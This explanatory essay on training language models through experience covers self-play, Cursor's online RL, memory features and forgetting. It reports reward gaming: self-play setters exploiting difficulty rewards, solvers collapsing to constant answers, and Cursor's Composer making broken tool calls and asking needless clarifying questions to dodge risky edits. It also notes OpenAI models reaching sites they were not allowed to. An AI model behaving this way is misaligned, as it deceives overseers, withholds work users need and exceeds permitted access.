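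The method starts from expert demonstrations, which record each situation an expert met and the action the expert took. In every situation, the model proposes several other actions, carries them out and records the result, such as an error message or a new page. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of learning from these records.

In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what it will observe after an action. If it enters an impossible date on a flight-booking site, for example, it learns to predict the error message. Afterwards it imitates the expert as usual. This is close to the world model that Silver and Sutton want, except that the agent doesn't use its predictions to plan.

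In self-reflection, a language model compares the outcome of an expert's action with the outcome of its own and explains why the expert's was better. Suppose a user wants a shirt for at most $20. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the model tries a red one for $30. The model might explain that the red shirt exceeds the budget. It then learns to produce this explanation followed by the expert's action.

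The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the three small models in the study.

| Environment | Imitation only | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
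| Realistic websites (WebArena) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain over imitation of 9.6 points. But across their 24 combinations of model and environment, the gains average only about 5 points for implicit world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection, so the 9.6 figure seems to reflect the best results in each environment.

Even a gain of 5 points supports the view that the shift has begun, at least for small models, because the comparison is reasonably fair. Implicit world modelling used the same total number of updates as imitation. It also did better on tasks unlike those in training. On household tasks of this kind, it raised Llama's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

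Observing the outcomes mattered too. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those reasons lowered its success in the online shop from 47.3% to 25.0%. The advantage of early experience also lasted through later RL in three environments that do provide rewards, where models that had gone through early experience finished up to 6.4 points ahead of those that had only imitated.

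The method needs fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitation, and sometimes matched it with half as many. But self-reflection still assumes that the expert's action was the best one, so an agent that found a better action would learn an argument against that action.

### Absolute Zero

Some researchers have removed both human demonstrations and human-written tasks from one stage of training. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model propose small programming puzzles and solve them, with a Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) as its environment. The "zero" refers only to that stage, because the model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining.

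Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose a program removes repeated letters from a word and puts the rest in alphabetical order, so that "banana" becomes "abn". The model can turn this into three kinds of puzzle:

- deduction: given the program and "banana", predict the output
- abduction: given the program and "abn", find an input that produces it
- induction: given a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program

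For deduction and abduction, one round of training works as follows:

1. In its role as proposer, the model reads some earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that differ from them. The only example it has at the very beginning is a function that returns its input unchanged.
2. The interpreter runs the program. A puzzle is valid only if the program finishes without an error, avoids certain packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output when run again. That output becomes the correct answer.
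3. In its role as solver, the model attempts the puzzle several times, and the interpreter checks each attempt. For abduction it runs the program on the proposed input, so "ban" is as good an answer as "banana".
4. A correct attempt earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.
5. An update trains the model in both roles.

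If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward falls to 0.125 for seven successes and zero for eight. The proposer therefore does best with puzzles the solver can barely solve, and it has to find harder ones as the solver improves. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier puzzle and writes new inputs for it. The solver sees half of the examples and writes a program, which the interpreter tests on the other half, so memorising the visible examples doesn't help.

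Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of models that other teams had trained by RL on human-written tasks. Each score in the table is an average of the coding and mathematics results, and the last column shows the score of the best of those other models with the same starting point.

| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | After RL on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
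| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best one trained on human tasks by 1.8 points (50.4 to 48.6), but the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When the starting model was the same, training on self-made puzzles gave clearly better results than training on human tasks for the Coder version, and slightly worse results for the other two. These results are still impressive for a method that uses no human-written tasks, since the best competitor was trained on 57,000 mathematics problems.

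The largest gains came in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. The Coder version's average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Practice in reasoning about programs may improve reasoning in general. But a Qwen model also improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards, so some of the gain may come from drawing out ability the model already had. Llama's much smaller improvement fits that explanation.

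Learning to propose good puzzles contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain Qwen model only to solve puzzles, not to propose them, it scored 45.4, achieving four fifths of the full gain. Larger models improved more, by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 updates, while the larger ones continued.

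### Agreement instead of a checker

A code interpreter can check answers to coding puzzles but not to questions about history. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside checker. It trains two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers each question several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct, and the challenger gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

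Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

If five of eight answers to a question make the same mistake, training makes that mistake more likely. The method can therefore help only while the most common answer is usually right. R-Zero is also a doubtful example of learning from experience, because nothing outside the model responds to its answers. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the interpreter can return a result the model did not predict.

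*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends this kind of self-play to agents that can search for information. It attributes earlier methods' weak results on open-domain questions partly to a lack of tools and varied data, and reports that its own agents match or exceed strong agents trained on human-curated questions.

### Breaking software and repairing it

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a real codebase in an isolated container, without any bug reports. The model had to work out how to run the tests, break the program, and then repair it in a separate attempt.

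To create a bug, the model changes the code and removes or weakens the tests that would catch the change. Programs then check that a minimum number of tests pass on the original code and that enough of them fail once the bug is in place. If the bug affects several files, they also restore each file separately, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every change contributes to the bug. The solver receives the missing tests as a specification and must make the full set pass.

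The model gets a reward of −1 for creating an invalid bug. For a valid bug, the reward is −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it, and otherwise 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds, 0.1 if four do, and −0.575 if seven do. The broken code from a failed repair can become a new bug. Such bugs resemble programmers' mistakes more than a deleted file does.

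The starting model was Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, before RL. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same model in the same containers with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The self-play version scored higher throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and it had trained only on problems specified by tests.

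This is stronger evidence than the comparisons in *Absolute Zero*, because both versions had the same starting model and training settings. It suggests that the people who describe bugs and select tests can be replaced, at least when there is a lot of code to practise on, though the programmers who wrote that code are harder to replace. Asking the model to introduce a bug produced trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The best results came from telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes recorded in the project's history, so some of its tasks brought back problems that people had already solved.

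Each run used 512 GPUs for 150 updates, which is large for published research on self-play. DeepSeek and Cursor, which have released models, report training on tasks that models made. But neither says that the model setting the tasks also learns from how well the solver does, which is the defining feature of this kind of self-play.

### Why the improvement stops

Playing Go forces both sides to improve, but setting and solving tasks doesn't. The setter is rewarded for tasks of a certain difficulty, and it can often produce them without teaching the solver anything.

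Wei and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts per bug, the setter earns the most reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. A setter could exploit this by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time. It would keep earning the highest possible reward, and the solver would have nothing to learn. Requiring tests to give the same result each time doesn't entirely prevent this, because a test can derive a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code.

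Setters may also fail in a simpler way, by getting stuck on one kind of task. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the setter can keep adding digits. It can also chain unrelated problems together. A solver that gets each problem right 60% of the time will get all three in a chain right about 22% of the time. If it improves to 80%, the setter can lengthen the chain to seven problems and bring the rate back to about 21%. The difficulty stays near the ideal, but the solver never sees a new kind of problem.

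*R-Diverse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, with self-play improving a model at first and then collapsing as the tasks lose variety. A program may compare new questions only with others in the same batch, so the setter can reuse old ideas in later rounds. It may also count a reworded question as a new task. For example, a question about two taps filling a bath and one about two painters decorating a house look different but require the same calculation.

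*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer stagnated early in training, around when the solver stopped improving, and that standard measures of variety did not detect this. Blocking random parts of the proposer's vocabulary kept the questions more varied and raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score by 4.4 points. So at least part of the plateau came from the questions rather than a limit on what the solver could learn.

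Bad tasks may be a bigger danger than badly designed rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the filter that decides which tasks enter training from the reward for solving them. With a strict filter, training remained stable under every reward they tested, even one given only for the solver agreeing with itself. Without the filter, none of those rewards prevented collapse.

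A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can get a perfect score by answering "7" to every question. Oddly, Pu and colleagues found that such a solver collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the right answers. They attribute this to the proposer's clean, consistent tasks, on which the solver can most quickly learn to agree with itself for the wrong reasons.

These findings are consistent with *Absolute Zero*, where training the proposer helped only a little. Wei and colleagues likewise found that a setter rewarded only for producing valid bugs did almost as well as one also rewarded for difficulty. Over short runs, a supply of new tasks that pass a strict check seems to matter more than a setter that has learned to choose them well.

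Self-play remains much harder in subjects without a reliable checker. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. Using a model as the judge could make self-play possible in more subjects, but the solver may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is the same problem Karpathy described.

Wei and colleagues doubt that extensive self-play can teach a model to communicate better with people. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Perfectly selfish players would accept any amount above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. Models that practised only with each other could become very good at playing each other and still make offers that people would reject.

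### Two hundred rounds of self-play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the decline in quality over a much longer run. They used 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained with RL to write proofs. One copy of the model, the solver, tried to prove the statements. For each one it hadn't yet proved, a second copy, the conjecturer, wrote an easier related statement, and a third, the guide, scored the new statement for relevance and clarity.

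The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. A statement of ideal difficulty therefore earns no reward if the guide scores it zero.

Without the guide, more than 80% of the conjecturer's statements eventually ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", which made them long and complicated but useless as preparation. With the guide, the share stayed close to that in the original collection. Keeping the conjecturer fixed didn't work well either, because the solver soon ran out of useful problems. Training the task-setter therefore seems to matter more in long runs than it did in the shorter ones.

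In fewer than 80 rounds, self-play passed the ceiling that Bailey and colleagues had estimated for their best ordinary RL method. Self-play's own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the statements than a version with 671 billion parameters. This comparison is less informative than the one with ordinary RL, because the large model had four attempts at each statement, whereas the small one had eight per round, or about 1,600 in total, and got credit if any of them succeeded.

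The result shows that self-play can keep helping for much longer than earlier experiments suggested, although the gains are still estimated to reach a ceiling. Bailey and colleagues measured success on the statements the model was practising on, so the result doesn't show how much it improved at mathematics in general. People also remained involved. The statements came mostly from a collection of human mathematics problems, and the researchers read the conjecturer's output in a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw.

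### Is the practice world too small?

Sutton and Javed have a more basic objection to synthetic data and simulated worlds, based on what Sequoia Capital calls their "big world hypothesis". This hypothesis is that the world is too complex for any agent to capture, so an agent's picture of it always needs correcting. A simulator can't correct that picture where the simulator is wrong.

In DeepSeek's database for the trip from Hangzhou, a hotel has a price and a location, but it never loses a reservation or turns out to be next to a building site. An agent could therefore learn to satisfy every rule in the checker and still plan bad holidays. R-Zero is even more vulnerable to this problem because the model supplies the questions, the answers and the standard of correctness.

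Sutton's objection applies less well to code. A Python interpreter is the same program that engineers use, not a simplified model of a computer, so an error it reports is a real consequence of the agent's action even if a model invented the task. He could still object that such an environment contains too little of the world, and Wei and colleagues partly agree. They argue that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of the language but none of the knowledge that programmers have built into real software. They therefore recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and limiting self-play.

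Real code gives models a much larger environment to practice in, but it is still a record of what people have already done. An agent that repairs a stored codebase learns whether the tests pass, but not what happens when people use the repaired program.

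## Do released models keep learning from use?

People use released language models to change programs they depend on, and they may find out within an hour whether the changes work. The model usually learns nothing from the results, and its weights stay the same until the developer replaces it, often after several months. A forum essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, says that no frontier model can learn in its weights during use. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, quotes Patel's complaint about such models: "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." Of Silver and Sutton's four features, a continuing stream of experience is the furthest from ordinary practice.

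Conversations can still influence later models. OpenAI and Anthropic train on some of their users' chats, so a new model may benefit from corrections that people gave an old one. But the new model learns from what another model did months earlier, and it may merely imitate the better answers.

### Four hundred million requests a day

The clearest exceptions come from Cursor. Its Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept.

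Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore receives an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance receives −0.15. The model gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

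Cursor chose to change the Tab model itself rather than train a separate program to hide bad suggestions, because the model already had a much richer representation of the code than such a program would. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate program of roughly this kind in 2022. It was a small filter that considered 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

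The training method needs on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and observe how people respond to it before calculating the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate, so they accept about as many suggestions as before and reject fewer. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, reducing rejections from 700 to about 487. Tab seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That is hard to learn from human text because a finished program contains no record of when a suggestion would have been a nuisance.

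### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, write that a training container can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate. Real users remove that source of error. Each round of training works as follows:

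1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. The editor records how they respond to its work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
4. An update adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to make sure that it has not become much worse at anything.
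6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It uses very large batches because people's reactions are an unreliable signal. Someone may undo a good edit because they changed their mind about the feature.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest: if the 3.13% is a relative change, users who had complained after 10 in every 100 responses would now complain after about 9.7. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the length of the tests or a margin of error.

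They also don't compare this training with the same amount of further practice on simulated tasks, so learning from users' reactions may not improve the model more for the same computation. The result still supports the view that the shift has begun more directly than most benchmark scores do, because a released language model changed in response to what people did with its work, and afterwards people kept slightly more of that work.

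### Broken tools and needless questions

Composer also learned two habits that Cursor had not intended. One was making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples could not bring a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0 because it is left out of training. Training can still encourage broken calls, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. When an update makes failed attempts less probable, other responses become more probable, including broken calls. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls in training and treating them as failures.

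The other habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A vague request may need such a question, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. In Tab, a reward of zero for silence teaches the model to hold back bad suggestions, but a similar rule in Composer gave the model a way to avoid difficult work.

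These failures are good evidence that Composer learned from the consequences of its actions. It is unlikely to have copied the broken calls from people, who have no reason to sabotage their own tools to protect a score. But those consequences came from Cursor's scoring rules, not from what happened to the users' programs.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who need working code will object, whereas in a simulation it only produces a higher score. This is true when users can see the problem and the reward reflects their reaction. In Composer's case, users couldn't see the faults, which were in how Cursor converted their reactions into rewards.

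### Is a user's reaction a grounded reward?

Silver and Sutton count a user's reaction as grounded if it comes after the effects of the model's action have appeared. They interpret "effect" broadly, since their list of possible grounded signals includes "likes" alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption. Cursor's rewards are grounded by that standard.

The signals differ in how much the user knows, though. A Tab user decides in a moment, usually before running the code. Pressing the key directly measures success at saving typing, but it is only a prediction that the software will work, much like a contractor's rating. An edit that remains in the codebase is better evidence because the programmer has had time to run it, but a security hole can remain there unnoticed for years.

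Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so faults that take longer to appear hardly affect its training. Cursor expects agents to work on their own for longer and users to return only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but more informative, because people would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Javed counts both products as continual learning, but he told Sequoia Capital that he would want to teach his own copy of a model something specific without fighting with "100,000 other people" over what it learns. If one user likes a comment on every line and most others delete such comments, Composer will learn to leave them out. The stream of experience therefore comes from all users together, and no agent learns about one person over many months, as Silver and Sutton's health assistant would.

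Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. A start-up called Trajectory already sells something similar, according to the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia. Customers connect an open model to their applications and collect data on its performance, and Trajectory's platform retrains the model automatically. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, use the platform to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation. Investors valued the 18-person company at $300 million, but Inc. Russia doesn't report how much its customers' models have improved.

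### Lessons from a frozen lake

Cursor can score reactions because it controls the editor. Most developers can't see what happens on a user's computer, and the programs and websites a model uses there usually reply in words rather than numbers. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model on such replies without any reward.

In their method, the model first reads records of its own attempts and writes general lessons from them. Then a frozen copy of the model reads these lessons along with the start of an attempt, while the model in training sees only the start. The model in training writes a response, and an update moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the copy. After training, the model no longer needs to read the lessons. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 work in much the same way, but in this method the advice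 comes from the model's earlier experience.

Suppose the model has to choose between moving up and moving right, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The copy, which has read that squares marked H are deadly, gives "up" a probability of 0.05 because an H lies there. The training minimises a measure of disagreement called the reverse KL divergence:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83

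If the model lowers its own probability of "up" to 0.1, the disagreement falls to about 0.02. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* and also applied it to mathematics.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two text games whose rules they had removed. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a nine-square grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of games that two of these models won.

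| What the model could use | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Its lessons, as text | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Its lessons, trained into the weights | 31.1% | 21.4% |

Unprocessed records were much less useful. In Sokoban, they raised the success rate to 10.9% when the model could read them and to only 7.8% after it trained on them. A model's own lessons also worked better than a stronger model's. In Frozen Lake, the smaller model reached only 22.7% when it trained on lessons from a model with 4 billion parameters, possibly because some of the advice was too hard for it to follow.

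The improvement came entirely from the model's own interaction with the games, and Dong and colleagues got further gains by repeating the cycle. But the tests are tiny. The game's original instructions put the start and the goal in opposite corners. If the experiment did the same, there are only 21 ways to place two holes on the other seven squares, so the 128 test maps must include many repeats. Even so, the trained model failed more than two thirds of the time. The experiment also had no real users, so it shows only how a model could learn from deployment.

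### Echo

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used data from people using their code-completion tool at work. The tool had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each sent an average of 273 requests a day.

When a request arrives, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer has moved on, then treats whatever is between those two pieces of code as the right answer. For example, the model might suggest "sum(prices)" for a total, and the programmer might change it to "sum(prices) * 1.2" to include tax. The team then trains the model to produce the corrected version given the original surrounding code. Another language model shortens long answers and filters out errors and passwords. For every ten samples of code, the team included about one in which the right answer was to suggest nothing.

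The team trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 such samples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model did more than withhold bad suggestions. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, which makes it unlikely that the model had merely adapted to the habits of Tencent's staff.

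These gains are much larger than Composer's, but they are weaker evidence of learning from experience. Tencent's engineers spent the five months improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data, so the steady rise reflects their work and not a model that kept learning on its own. The model is also trained to imitate the code that a programmer finally left in the file, whatever the model had suggested. The system could have collected much the same samples from programmers who worked without suggestions. A fair test would compare Echo with a model trained on code written without them.

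Dong and colleagues contrast their method with training on "human data". Under the definitions in Silver and Sutton's essay, it seems to fall between human data and experience, since a person's correction is a consequence of the model's action, but the model learns to copy the person. Echo can also learn people's shortcuts, because it treats a quick workaround that a programmer leaves in place as the correct answer.

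### Memory without new weights

Large AI companies have mostly chosen to give models notes instead of changing their weights. ChatGPT at first remembered only a list of saved facts, many of which went out of date. In April 2025, the month of Silver and Sutton's essay, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which goes through a user's past conversations and selects what to keep. Anthropic has introduced a feature of the same name that reviews the history of its Claude Managed Agents after a session. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs* reports that Anthropic's feature raised the share of tasks that agents completed for Harvey. Neither feature's description mentions changing the model's weights.

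Whether such a system learns from experience depends on the definition. VentureBeat sees "glimmers" of Silver and Sutton's streams in memory systems and in long context windows, which let a model read more text at once. The first footnote of their essay supports this view, because it counts adaptation in context if the adaptation responds to feedback from the environment. An agent meets that condition if it notes "the tests on this project need version 3 of the library" after a failed run and reads the note a month later. Simply recording a user's statement that they are vegetarian doesn't meet it.

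Sutton's later standard excludes both. He told Sequoia Capital that learning should include the kind of change that formed a language model's concepts, and that this change should happen more than once. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but gives an example of learning that context can't replace. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, and need two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written instruction to watch their feet would be correct, but it wouldn't enable them to walk.

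Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research argue that context has the same mathematical effect inside the network as changing some of its weights. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 3 and gives 6. If the context changes the input to 4, the output becomes 8, as it would if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen to about 2.67. But the stored weight is still 2, so the effect disappears when the context is removed. Memory files preserve the effect only by putting the text back into the context each time.

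Notes can improve performance within these limits. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Experience Scaling*, had Llama 3 turn records of earlier questions into short lessons and look up the relevant ones later. On unseen high-school biology questions, the lessons improved accuracy by 4.6% over the model alone and by 3% over a model that could look up the raw records. As lessons accumulated, however, many were redundant and began to hurt performance. Merging similar lessons usually helped, but merging too many removed details that the model needed. In the game experiments, success also stopped rising as the notes filled the available space, but training the lessons into the weights raised it further.

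### Why updates destroy old knowledge

If changing the weights can do more than notes can, the obvious solution is to update a model after every interaction. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first observed in 1989, according to IBM's *What is catastrophic forgetting?*

A very small network shows how an update can damage old knowledge. It multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. A new example requires (1, 0) to give 3. Training on this example alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second input was 0. The network gets the new example right, but the old inputs now give 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both examples, and training on the two together would find them, so the error came from training on only the new example.

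Language models have billions of weights, but many skills depend on the same ones. Larger models don't seem to forget less. IBM cites a 2023 study in which they forgot more than smaller ones, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions similar evidence. To limit forgetting, developers mix old data with new or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a few added ones. Cursor's large batches also help, because thousands of users together exercise many of the model's skills.

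Training a model on its own responses, known as on-policy data, can also reduce forgetting. Dong and colleagues at Microsoft compared their method, which does this, with one in which the model copied answers from the version that had read the lessons. The copying model became clearly worse at following ordinary instructions as training went on, while theirs stayed close to its original level. In the ICML 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that learning in context could also help, because a model that can identify its task from the context can direct an update at the relevant weights.

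Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but his company's cure requires training a new model from scratch. Even with a complete cure, developers would still have to evaluate and align a model that keeps changing, and Chan points out that many methods for doing this assume a model that doesn't change. Cursor tests each checkpoint, but a company that releases a new one every five hours can't run a week-long test on each one first.

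### Google's model that sleeps

Of the three largest American developers of language models, Google has published the most relevant research. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) describes models as sets of nested learning processes, an approach meant to reduce forgetting. Some parts of such a model change quickly and hold recent information, while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge.

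*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) adds a schedule for moving information from the fast parts to the slow ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model takes in text while awake and keeps it in short-term memory. During sleep it accepts no input. It first activates unused groups of weights and trains them to reproduce the contents of short-term memory, so the new facts don't overwrite old ones. It then "dreams" by generating text from random combinations of its specialised parts, selecting the most useful samples, and training on them.

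In one test, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another and hardly got worse at the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. It also learned facts from documents better than a model trained on them in the usual way, and the method improved mathematical reasoning in an open model with 8 billion parameters. Google presented this as research in a post on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal discusses what would happen "if this design ships".

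Google's method does more to keep a model learning than to change what it learns from. The model alternates between reading documents and training on its own text, but it doesn't act and observe the results. Synapse, a Georgia Tech method for adding news to a released model, has the same limit. Inc. Russia reports that the Georgia Tech team trained models on articles and questions about invented events set in the 2030s. According to that report, Llama 3.1 then answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives, although looking facts up in a database still worked better for exact figures. Google's method could in principle also store lessons from an agent's actions, so it may prove more useful for the "full" reading once someone combines it with rewards from use.

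No frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to update its weights continually from use. In one respect, OpenAI has moved further from a live stream of experience. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, after some of them reached sites they were not supposed to.

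### Rewards from a laboratory

Silver and Sutton hoped that agents would eventually learn from physical experiments too, for instance by controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Testing whether a new alloy cracked would provide a grounded reward, because neither a programmer's scoring rule nor a user's opinion could change the result.

It would also be slow. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. A laboratory that ran 200 experiments a day would need more than 70 years to run that many. An agent would therefore have to learn much more from each experiment than whether it succeeded, perhaps by predicting every measurement and correcting its model of the material when a prediction was wrong.

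Simulated experiments are faster, and Silver and Sutton's example of a reward for discovering a stronger material uses measurements from a materials simulator. But Sutton's later objection to simulators applies here too, so some real experiments would be needed to identify alloys that crack in reality but not in the simulator.

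## Have the models reached results or ways of reasoning that people had not?

Many of the clearest cases of AI finding something new come from mathematics, where a proof is much quicker to test than an alloy. These cases are relevant to Silver and Sutton's predictions that agents learning from experience will find theorems and other knowledge that human data can't contain, and better ways of thinking than human language.

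A new result doesn't by itself show that a model learned from experience. The ability behind it may come from RL during training, or from search at the time of use, when a system makes thousands of attempts and a program picks out the good ones. The model may also combine published ideas that nobody had put together, which a model trained only on text might manage too. Most results probably draw on all three. Search can count as experience under the broad definition in Silver and Sutton's first footnote if the system adapts to the feedback, but only training changes the model itself.

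### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, relies mainly on search. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini models with some earlier programs and their scores, and the models generate changes. It then runs and scores the changed programs and stores the promising ones for later prompts.

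AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, because each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Splitting a four-by-four grid into blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method is the first improvement on this for complex numbers in 56 years, among methods that also work on blocks of larger grids. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

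Gemini's weights stayed fixed during the search, so RL on this problem did not produce the result. RL had presumably helped make Gemini a good programmer, but DeepMind did not measure that contribution. The result also drew on people's earlier work, since the starting program used a standard optimisation method. Results got worse when DeepMind removed the evolutionary search or used only a smaller Gemini model. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that a language model can help find something that no text contained, but only weak evidence about what RL adds.

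### Two problems out of 68

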